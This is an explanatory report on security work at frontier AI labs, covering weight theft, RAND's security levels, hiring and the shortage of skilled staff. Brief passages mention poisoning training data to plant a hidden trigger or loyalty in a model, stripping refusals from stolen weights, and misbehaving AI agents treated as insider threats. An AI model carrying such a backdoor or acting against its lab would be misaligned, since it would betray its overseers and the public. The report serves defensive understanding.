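# Security staff in AI labs: why they are scarce, and whether hiring people motivated by AI safety makes labs more secure

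## What do AI labs have to protect, and who does the protecting?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their security staff protect systems and secrets from intruders and from employees who abuse their position. Much of this work resembles security at a bank or a large software firm, but a thief could steal more in a single theft, and some of the likely thieves are more capable. Since 2019, some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have argued that a few very good security specialists, especially ones who share that worry, could make a large difference in these jobs.

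### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training uses a huge amount of computation and text to adjust the weights until the model answers well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

Model weights cost a great deal to make but very little to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The training figures are now far too low. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes investment of billions of dollars for the most powerful models. A thief avoids nearly all of that cost, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture,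 the design the weights fit into. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief also gets the model without its safeguards, as Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND centre behind the report, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A lab can monitor what customers do because the model runs on its own servers, but nobody monitors a stolen copy, and the thief can remove trained-in refusals with some further training. Nevo's main fear was that somebody would use a model to do something terrible, which the release of a newer model does nothing to prevent. He granted that stolen weights lose some of their value in economic competition between countries once the lab releases something better.

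The other asset is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the weights report, includes in this category new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it cheaply. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who learns a year's worth of secrets can get the same result with roughly a third of the computation.

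Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately, but gets only that one model. A stolen training method has to be used to train a model first, so it is of little use to anyone without chips, data and engineers. For a thief who has them, it improves every model he trains afterwards.

Weights and secrets also leak differently. Weights fill terabytes, and a lab can keep them in a few places and monitor the data that leaves. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to copy out. A secret may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. So a lab could guard its weights very well and still lose much of its lead through what its researchers say.

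### Who might want them

Competitors could save years of work and the cost of training by stealing a lab's models and methods. Criminals may have no use for a training method themselves, but they can sell it. States have the broadest motives, since a frontier model matters to them both economically and militarily. They also have by far the best means of stealing one.

Insider threat concerns all of these groups. The term covers harm by anyone with legitimate access, whether through theft, leaking, coercion or carelessness. The clearest public case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice reported in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud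 account while holding talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They contained no model weights, so the case is evidence about leaks of technical knowledge rather than theft of a model.

An insider threat can start with a job application. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

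Nevo used a simple calculation to show why trust alone is a weak defence. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent confident that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The result depends heavily on the assumed confidence. At 99.9 percent per person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent. The calculation also treats the employees as independent of one another, and nobody has measured the true figure for lab staff. But the argument for giving fewer people access holds for any reasonable choice of numbers.

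### RAND's framework

The RAND report is the closest the field has to a common scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff from frontier labs and from government.

RAND began by sorting attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The lowest class is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is vulnerable. The third includes crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth is routine operations by leading state hacking groups, and the fifth is the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND grouped disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

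Next they listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main defences, for instance by finding a forgotten and poorly guarded copy
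- AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with machine-learning software
- nontrivial access to data or networks, including eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover
- supply chain attacks, through a vendor or a piece of outside code
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job

Only 15 of the 38 fall into the first four categories, which RAND treats as digital cybersecurity. The other 23 involve buildings, suppliers, people, stray signals or features specific to AI. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one route that works. A lab that hired only network engineers, even excellent ones, would leave much of the list uncovered.

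In the third step, the experts judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. In its press release, RAND (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the layers of software that train and run a model. The most capable state would succeed at the same attack more than 80 percent of the time.

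These percentages describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection, not against a well-defended lab. Success means that the attacker gets usefully closer to the weights, but may still be several steps away. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. More attackers also make a success more likely, so ten independent attempts with a 15 percent chance each would produce at least one success about 80 percent of the time.

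RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives one measure from each level and what RAND listed under the capacity of the security team.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One concrete measure | Capacity of the security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) | Basic incident response |
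| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Qualified people available at all times |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard | Experience with advanced persistent threats: skilled, usually state-backed intruders who stay hidden for long periods |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | Ability to discover zero-days; authority to hold firm against other departments |
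| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in storage sit on a completely isolated network | No addition to SL4 |

The last column affects whom a lab needs to hire. Up to SL2, a lab mostly needs competent people who apply known good practice everywhere. From SL3 it needs people who have faced serious adversaries, and at SL4 it also needs people who can find flaws nobody has reported. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. According to ProtoThema, assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

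The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. The higher levels are best read as informed proposals, since nobody outside the intelligence community has much evidence to test them against.

### The jobs

Job adverts give a fair picture of how AI labs divide up security work. They show whom a lab wants to hire, but not how many security staff it has or how good they are.

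Security engineers build the defences. OpenAI's advert for a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists projects such as encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), isolating networks and controlling the routes to the weights. Anthropic divides similar work among many teams, according to *Team Pillars*, its undated guide for applicants. The Identity and Secrets team manages who and what can access the weights, while other teams harden operating systems or firmware.

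Detection and response staff assume that some attacks will get through. They collect records of activity across the company's systems, look for signs of intrusion, contain any intruder, and repair the damage. OpenAI wants its Global Detection and Response Lead to have at least ten years of experience in cybersecurity and a Top Secret clearance, or to be willing and eligible to get one.

Insider-risk staff investigate colleagues. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* looks for abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and works with the HR and legal departments when a case opens. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for this kind of role.

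Threat intelligence staff study attackers. According to the advert for its *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job, OpenAI's investigators trace both the groups that target the company and those that misuse its models for hacking. The equivalent job at Anthropic includes analysing malicious software and searching the company's own systems for traces of known groups.

Physical security is close to a separate profession. OpenAI's Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead oversees barriers, doors, cameras and guards, and OpenAI looks for candidates with at least twelve years in corporate security, the police or the armed forces. It offers base pay of $162,400 to $225,000 for the job, compared with $347,000 to $490,000 for the head of detection and response.

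A chief information security officer (CISO) is usually in charge of protecting a company's information. OpenAI gave that title to Dane Stuckey, who had held it at the data-analysis company Palantir, according to heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI*. Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix for the same role, and Anthropic's previous security chief, Jason Clinton, became the deputy, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*.

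### Security, safety and motive

People outside the field often confuse AI security with AI safety. AI security keeps people and systems from getting access they should not have, while AI safety keeps AI from causing serious harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them slightly differently, by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. But under that definition, a terrorist's misuse of a chatbot is a security problem even if the terrorist is a paying customer who has not broken into anything.

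AI safety and security overlap in protecting a model's weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good if someone steals the model and trains the refusals away. Some labs have therefore tied security to safety in their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out precautions for increasingly capable models, and the company has advertised a job running the security work needed to meet it. The two fields also overlap on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, because an agent that misbehaves is an insider threat as well as a safety problem. Anthropic's identity team controls what agents may access inside the company, much as it does for employees.

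The overlap explains why some people who care about AI safety take security jobs. In this report, safety-motivated staff are people who take a job mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whatever their role. Conventional security staff are security professionals whom a lab hires for skill and experience and who have no particular concern about that risk. The term "conventional" is not a judgment of their quality.

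Concern about AI safety and skill at security don't always go together. Some people have both, but a person worried about AI catastrophe may never have secured a server, and a veteran of state-level intrusions may think the worry is overblown. A person's job doesn't show their motive either. A careers board run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, lists Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* under "AI safety & policy", so a safety-motivated reader and a former counterintelligence officer might well apply for the same vacancy.

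If the lab can choose between those two applicants, it matters what each would do differently in the job, but if it can find neither, the shortage is the more pressing problem. This report therefore asks why people with the right skills are so scarce, especially those who are also motivated by AI safety, and whether that motive makes a lab more secure than the same skills would without it.

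## Why do some people think a few security specialists could matter so much?

The argument grew out of Open Philanthropy's search for a full-time security expert, which began in February 2018. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gives some of its money to organisations that try to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs), such as those from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The expert would judge which security measures were feasible and how far they would deter attackers, help grantees put them in place, and draw more security people into this kind of work. Two of Open Philanthropy's staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) that it had still hired nobody by the middle of 2019. They suggested that some people who already worried about catastrophe should consider learning security.

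### Why the search failed

Senior security professionals had told Zabel and Muehlhauser that good people could choose from many attractive jobs, and this one was unusual. It involved serving both a grantmaker and grantees with different needs, matched no standard job title, and would earn little prestige in the profession. Zabel and Muehlhauser also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and they hesitated to show a newcomer where sensitive systems were weak. Open Philanthropy's role as a funder made hiring harder still, since grantees might feel obliged to work with whomever it hired, even if they had misgivings.

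Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said he had never seen a hiring nightmare like the one in security. He once asked a security professional to look out for suitable candidates, and the professional laughed because everyone asked for the same favour. The story appears in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews from 80,000 Hours. Much of the later argument was made through 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of the effective altruism movement.

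Most of these obstacles would not be a problem for a frontier lab in 2026, which can offer prestige, a recognised job title and colleagues who know how to assess an applicant. Only the tight market and the worry about giving strangers access would affect a lab just as much. The failed search is therefore good evidence that this employer, which was unusual, struggled to fill an unusual job, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to hire security staff.

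### The argument, premise by premise

Zabel and Muehlhauser did not set their case out formally, but it comes to roughly this, with tampering added from later versions:

1. Theft of an advanced AI system, or tampering with it, could lead to catastrophe.
2. A better security team makes theft and tampering less likely.
3. People who are good enough for such a team are rare.
4. A recruit who cares about catastrophic risk would do useful things that an equally skilled recruit would not.

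They concluded that a member of a lab's security team could do a lot of good if they were better at the job than their replacement, understood the problem of AI safety and security better, or both. The replacement is whoever would otherwise have held the post, or nobody if it would have stayed empty. Someone who is much better at security than the next candidate can therefore do a lot of good without caring about AI catastrophe. Only the condition about understanding gives a reason to prefer staff motivated by AI safety.

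#### Could a theft be catastrophic?

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected theft to do harm in two ways. A malicious or careless thief might become the first to deploy an AI powerful enough to transform society. Theft could also make a race between AI projects more dangerous, because a lab has less reason to hold back a finished model for months of testing if it expects thieves to have the model soon.

Karnofsky went further in 2023, saying that in almost every story he could tell of AI turning out well, nobody evil steals the weights, whichever danger from AI the story was about. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career review from 2026, adds tampering to the argument. It warns that an attacker could poison a model's training data to give it a hidden trigger or a lasting loyalty to the attacker.

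The security technologist Bruce Schneier, whom 80,000 Hours also interviewed, had much less faith in secrecy. He expected the best AI systems at the time to be out of date within six months, and thought companies should assume their secrets would get out and rely on moving fast. Moving fast is a reasonable response to losing a commercial lead, but it doesn't address Nevo's fear that somebody will do something terrible with a stolen model.

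#### Does a better team make theft less likely?

Few people doubt that a few security specialists could make a large difference against ordinary criminals, but states are harder to stop. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, suggested that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which a large state would willingly pay.

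Karnofsky replied that security is a matter of degree. Difficult operations often fail, and a state that fails several times may lose months, during which the lab could build a better model. A state that risks getting caught is also in a different position from one that can steal a model unnoticed, especially if other countries would punish the theft. And if a lab's own experts say that a model isn't safe from theft, its leaders at least know about the risk. Nova DasSarma, who ran security at Anthropic in 2022, told 80,000 Hours that a lab that notices an attack while it is happening has a better chance of keeping its models contained for longer.

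These replies make the premise plausible but don't show how large the effect is. A delay of a few months matters a lot if AI is advancing very quickly and the lab uses the time well, but little otherwise.

#### Why does it matter that good people are rare?

If a lab could easily find ten equally good candidates, it would hardly matter if one of them turned the job down. The argument therefore works only when a recruit is clearly better than the next-best candidate, or is the only one. Wiblin thought this was the case, and that one outstanding individual could "move the needle".

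#### What would a motivated recruit do differently?

Zabel and Muehlhauser compared people of similar experience and talent, some of whom had a prior interest in catastrophic risk and some of whom did not. They thought that the first group might:

- concentrate more on resisting states
- pay more attention to the issues that matter most for the safety and strategy of very advanced AI
- in biosecurity, work more with academics and think tanks
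- be more practised at making explicit predictions, estimating cost-effectiveness and giving larger harms proportionally more weight

They also hoped that a security specialist concerned about AI safety would be a good influence on the whole lab, for instance by increasing demand for work on preventing accidents as well as misuse.

The list was a set of guesses, and its authors worded it as one, but they drew on some experience. Open Philanthropy had tried a few security consultants without success, and the authors reported that experienced experts did not readily adapt their usual thinking to unusual threats. Jarrah Bloomfield, in a career review that 80,000 Hours published in January 2023, explained this by saying that standard security advice serves companies that want to make money and satisfy regulators, so somebody who understands what else is at stake can tailor the work to it and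 have an "outsized impact relative to another potential hire".

A reader of Bloomfield's review questioned this, asking whether an organisation could just tell its new security people what it was worried about. The reply described a conversation with the chief information security officer of a large tech company, who recommended that AI labs buy cyber insurance. The writer objected that insurance would do nothing about a foreign state using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The officer first pointed out that nobody could sue the lab over that, then agreed. The writer put this down to the officer being unused to thinking about harm beyond the company, not to callousness.

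The anecdote supports both sides. The officer's first instinct was to protect the company's money, and a lab that followed such instincts might leave the worst dangers uncovered. But the officer understood the concern after only one conversation. Motivated recruits have little advantage if an hour's briefing can give other staff most of the same priorities, but the advantage could be large if people return to old habits when nobody is arguing with them. One conversation can't show which is more common.

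Taking state attackers seriously, the most important item on the 2019 list, has also become less distinctive. Many security professionals deliberately leave such attackers out of their plans, as the same reply noted, so a recruit who insisted on including them might well have stood out in 2019. By 2026 labs were hiring former intelligence officers, who need no interest in AI safety to take foreign spies seriously. Recruits motivated by AI safety might still add attention to harms that don't affect the lab itself, and to dangers from the AI.

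### How the forecasts turned out

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that in 2019 there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 experts within ten years. They found it at least plausible that demand would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

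Demand has very probably passed 25, three years before that deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI together hired 55 people for counterintelligence alone between January and mid-November 2026, according to figures in Ma (2026), *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. These hires don't match the category in the forecasts, however, because they protect trade secrets, and nobody has counted how many of them took the job because of catastrophic risk. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, gives a closer match. It estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. But some of them do policy research rather than security engineering, and the estimate counts people at work, whereas the forecasts were about demand,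 which includes unfilled jobs.

By Chaver's numbers, the total has passed 75 if one counts people, but probably not if one counts full-time work. Either way, the forecasters were right about the direction and, if anything, too cautious.

Their success slightly weakens the argument, though. When the whole field needed 3 to 15 people, each of them would have been a large part of it. In early 2022 DasSarma was responsible for both Anthropic's information security and the engineering of its computing systems. 80,000 Hours introduced the interview by saying that, if very capable AI arrived within 10 or 20 years, she might have "one of the most important jobs in the world". That is much easier to believe about someone who runs a young company's security almost alone than about the 33rd counterintelligence hire of the year.

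### From concerned beginners to experienced professionals

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser were wary of recommending this path strongly, and they expected the training to be very hard, mainly for technical reasons. Their best guess was that interested people should train on a top team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency, and only if they could accept that they might not find a job directly relevant to catastrophic risk within the next couple of years. The shortage of security people made this less risky, because those who didn't find such a job would still have a well-paid profession. At least one reader followed the advice, commenting that the post had led to a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

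Others advised against this career path. Muehlhauser's side of the discussion recalled that these sceptics mostly doubted there would be many important jobs of this kind in the next couple of decades. 80,000 Hours thought in June 2020 that information security might be as promising for many people as its priority paths, the careers it recommends most highly, but it had not investigated enough to be sure.

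A follow-up in May 2022, by a member of Anthropic's security team and an AI governance researcher, shifted the emphasis to how hard the job was. A lab depends on a huge amount of outside software (the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code), and every researcher with a laptop gives attackers another way in. The two writers thought that protecting a lab from the most capable states would take an extraordinary effort, and they treated the idea that it could be done at all as an untested hypothesis. They wanted people to test it because many plans for developing AI safely fail if nobody can keep the AI from being stolen.

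In January 2023, Bloomfield's review described ways into information security for people with little or no background, including university courses, free online training and a first job on an IT help desk. In April, 80,000 Hours made the field a priority career path. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave reasons close to those of 2019. It said that AI labs and other key organisations often described security jobs as important and hard to fill, and that many of them wanted people who cared about preventing catastrophe. It also repeated that the skills would be valuable to anyone who ended up working elsewhere.

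In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours instead considers the work a much better fit for people who already have security experience, because learning enough about AI is much easier than learning security. Most jobs require little or no prior knowledge of AI, and people can learn what they need as they go. 80,000 Hours still suggests a few routes for beginners, such as mastering one narrow subfield quickly. A focus on catastrophic risks comes last on its list of things that help, after being able to work in the United States or Britain and being able to get a security clearance.

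Other organisations have moved the same way. Chaver lists mid-career security engineers from labs, large cloud companies and national security among the people the field most lacks, and says that Coefficient Giving would like to fund programmes that train security engineers in AI risk. Effective Altruism's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* listing describes a four-month programme for experienced professionals, and its *Opportunities Board* advertised a seven-day bootcamp for the same group in 2026. The 2019 plan was to teach security to people who worried about catastrophe, but the aim now is mostly to teach security professionals about catastrophe, as one commenter on the original post had proposed.

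This is a significant concession, because if someone can learn the relevant facts about AI in a week or on the job, a shortage of people who already know them is not a major obstacle, and understanding the problem better than one's replacement is only a temporary advantage. Security skills take years to develop, so a beginner who is worried about AI risk is a poor substitute for an expert who isn't, at least in the short run.

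Motive may still matter, because a course can explain a threat without making anyone care about it. Caring might affect whether an expert joins a lab, or keeps arguing for a costly precaution after the first refusal. The 2019 commenter added that many security people they knew rejected effective altruists' worries about catastrophe, so some may take the course and remain unconvinced. 80,000 Hours still says that far fewer security professionals work on the worst cases than on the modest harms of current models.

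Urgency also explains part of the change. In 2019 a beginner could spend five years at Google and still be in time to help. The 2026 review says the problems are now too pressing for AI specialists to spend years learning to think like security professionals. So the advice may have changed as much because time is short as because of anything learned about the value of motivated recruits.

### Who makes the argument

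The main proponents of this view are funders, career advisers and people who work in the field, and they are closely connected. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours before publishing it, and 80,000 Hours ran the form for readers who wanted security jobs. Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* that Open Philanthropy was the largest financial supporter of 80,000 Hours, and that Karnofsky's wife was the president of Anthropic, which benefits when more good people apply for security jobs.

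These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the people making it disclosed them. But agreement among Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and Anthropic's staff is closer to one opinion than to three. Their testimony is most useful on hiring, which several of them had tried to do. They had little evidence about what a motivated recruit would achieve that an equally good colleague would not, beyond disappointing experiences with a few consultants and a conversation about insurance.

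## Why are these people scarce, and will the shortage last?

Employers, recruiters and career advisers all talk about a shortage of security people, but they don't all mean the same thing. They may mean that there are:

- too few security workers of any kind
- too few with certain rare skills, even if many other security workers want jobs
- too few who will accept the pay on offer
- too few who care about catastrophic risk

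Ordinary training courses can relieve a general shortage fairly quickly, and higher pay works if suitable people are employed elsewhere. But neither will soon produce someone with ten years' experience dealing with foreign spies, and higher pay won't make people worry about AI catastrophe.

### Security workers in general

ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, used to publish a yearly "workforce gap". It asked security staff around the world how many people their organisations needed to be properly secure, then subtracted the number already working in security. ISC2 dropped the figure from *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, because respondents had come to see skills shortages as more pressing than a lack of staff.

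The gap was always a strange measure of a shortage, because it counted the extra workers security staff thought their employers needed, whether or not the employers would pay for them. An organisation that wants ten more people but has no money to hire them adds to the gap without having any vacancies. The total also combined every kind of security worker, so a surplus of one kind could hide a shortage of another.

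A shortage of security staff doesn't always lead to more hiring. According to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024), 67 percent of respondents to the 2024 edition of the survey reported a staff shortage, yet the world's security workforce grew by only 0.1 percent, to 5.5 million, after growing 8.7 percent the year before. ASIS International reported elsewhere that lack of budget had become the most common explanation for shortages, given by 39 percent of respondents. In 2025, ISC2 found that 30 percent of respondents said their organisations couldn't find people with the right skills, and 29 percent said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. Over the previous year, 39 percent had seen a hiring freeze and 24 percent had seen layoffs in their security teams.

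Job adverts are a better guide to what employers will pay for. The staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 American security adverts from January to September 2026 in its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), 26 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) gives the earlier totals: 273,498 in 2023, 244,911 in 2024 and 320,210 in 2025. The fall is large mainly because the 2025 count was so high, and the 2026 count is only about 4 percent below that of 2024. CyberSN couldn't tell whether employers wanted fewer people or had just returned to normal hiring. Adverts also don't show how long a post stays empty or whether anyone fills it. But a staffing firm makes money when companies hire, so CyberSN has little reason to understate demand.

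In ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), 56 percent of European respondents still call their teams understaffed, and 55 percent call them underfunded. The SANS Institute argues in *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) that headcount is the lesser problem, since 60 percent of organisations say their teams lack the right skills. SANS sells security training, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with what ISC2 found and with the fall in adverts. A frontier lab that needed a competent general-purpose security analyst in late 2026 could probably find one without much trouble.

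### Rare skills

The labs' demand has grown most visibly in counterintelligence, the work of catching spies. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring, counted 33 such positions at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence?*, a CzechCrunch article on the most sought-after jobs in AI, repeats those figures and gives 22 for OpenAI, up from 9, and 16 for the chipmaker Nvidia.

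It is less clear whether these were people hired or jobs advertised. CzechCrunch, Ma and the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026) describe them as people hired. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) uses a word for recruitment that could mean either. All four draw on reporting by Reuters. In the Reuters article that The Straits Times published as *Help wanted*, Revelio describes more roles "being posted", which sounds like adverts.

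If the figures are hires, Anthropic found 33 people with an unusual background in less than eleven months, so the shortage can't have been crippling. If they are job adverts, demand rose steeply, but some of the posts may still be unfilled. Either way, the figures measure demand better than shortage. Good measures of shortage would be how long posts stay open or how often a lab settles for a weaker candidate than it wanted, but the labs don't publish either.

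Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Huxiu turned this into a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic can't fill their security posts. But Falkenberg also said that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent", which suggests that the labs are outcompeting other employers.

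### Why the skills are rare

One cause is that few places teach defence against states. Government agencies and a handful of large companies do. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years. But John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, found that some smaller companies he advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Someone who had worked only at companies like these would have had little chance to practise defending against states.

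According to Huxiu, Anthropic wants a threat intelligence engineer with at least five years' experience, deep and demonstrable knowledge of a particular state-backed or criminal hacking group, and the ability to write production-quality code. Some former intelligence officers know these groups but can't write code of that quality, and many good programmers have never tracked a foreign intelligence service. Other companies also want people with intelligence experience. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years in counterintelligence.

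The need for machine learning knowledge shrinks the pool of candidates further. 80,000 Hours says that people with both security skills and AI expertise are fairly rare even inside frontier AI companies, and that demand is most acute in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking what other people's AI systems and chips are doing). A specialist who protects a training cluster has to understand how thousands of chips train a model together, and which of the researchers' shortcuts are dangerous.

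ISC2's figures can be misleading here because most companies want people who can use AI for security, whereas a frontier lab also needs people who can protect the AI models themselves. Respondents named AI more often than any other skill their teams needed, at 41 percent. When ISC2 asked which AI skills mattered, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats, and only 35 percent chose defending AI models from attack.

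The need for security clearances and trusted staff shrinks the pool further. A US clearance is normally open only to citizens, which rules out many excellent engineers in San Francisco. Labs also worry, as Open Philanthropy did, about showing strangers their weak points. According to Huxiu, Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the security company Verkada, recommends that companies with national security work check applicants' backgrounds, finances and social media, and use lie detectors where necessary. Each check slows hiring, and some good candidates will refuse to take part.

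Each requirement further reduces the number of candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one experienced security engineer in ten has worked against state attackers, that one in ten of those also understands machine-learning infrastructure, and that half of the people who meet both conditions could get a clearance and would move for the job. Then only 500 of 100,000 experienced engineers would be candidates. The true number could be much higher, because the traits often go together. Someone who has defended Google's data centres, for example, may well have the first two. But a large profession can easily contain very few people who meet every requirement.

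The last cause is the time it takes to gain experience. OpenAI's counterintelligence count more than doubled in a year, but a graduate who entered the field in January 2024 wouldn't meet an eight-year experience requirement until 2032. Employers in the wider market are also shifting their hiring from hands-on security work towards compliance, which will probably mean fewer experienced defenders in the 2030s. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that since 2023, governance, risk and compliance has grown from 9.4 to 14.8 percent of American security job adverts, while the engineers and analysts who build and run defences have fallen from 47.1 to 41.5 percent.

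### Pay

If suitable people exist but won't take the job, an employer can offer more money. OpenAI's adverts for work on insider threats give some idea of how much its offers have changed. The earliest, *Insider Risk Investigator*, was online by mid-January 2024, as Futurism reported. The most demanding is *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026).

| OpenAI job | Advertised | Minimum experience | Annual pay, without equity |
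|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Risk Investigator | January 2024 | 3 years | $225,000–275,000 |
| Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response | 2026 | 5 years | $266,000–385,000 |
| Senior Global Security Investigator | Spring 2026 | 8 years | $383,000–500,000 |

The middle of the pay range is 77 percent higher for the senior investigator than for the 2024 one, but these are different jobs. The 2024 investigator would study unusual activity on company systems, look into suspicious cases and teach colleagues about security. The senior investigator would already have specialised in geopolitical threats, and would lead cases lasting months and examine suppliers' hardware and software for tampering. The engineering job is closer in seniority to the 2024 post, and the middle of its range is only 30 percent higher, though it requires two more years of experience and involves more technical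 work. OpenAI is therefore recruiting at a more senior level now, and may also be paying more for the same person, but the adverts don't show how much each contributes to the higher pay.

Huxiu made a similar comparison but went too far in concluding that an ordinary investigator was no longer enough for OpenAI, since OpenAI has also been advertising the mid-level job. Huxiu also says the senior post requires a security clearance, but OpenAI will accept someone who is willing and eligible to get one. This matters for supply because people who have never worked for the government can apply.

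Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for a frontier lab. Most of the counterintelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to Reuters. Even at the top of that range, paying 33 people would cost $16.5 million a year, far less than the billions spent on the most powerful models. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security specialists, told Reuters that the pay reflects how scarce such people are, and that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards.

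Higher pay moves experienced people between employers much faster than it adds to their number. When a lab outbids an intelligence agency, the lab's shortage eases and the agency's gets worse. 80,000 Hours says that government jobs in AI security pay less than others, while even non-profits can match ordinary security salaries. The government therefore stands to lose the most. That is a problem for the labs too, because RAND thought they would probably need national security agencies' help to resist the most capable states.

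### People who care about catastrophic risk

The claim that too few security engineers care about catastrophic risk describes a different kind of shortage, since no employer has thousands of unfilled vacancies for such engineers. People who make this claim mean that more of these engineers would do a lot of good, which could be true even if every lab had a full security team.

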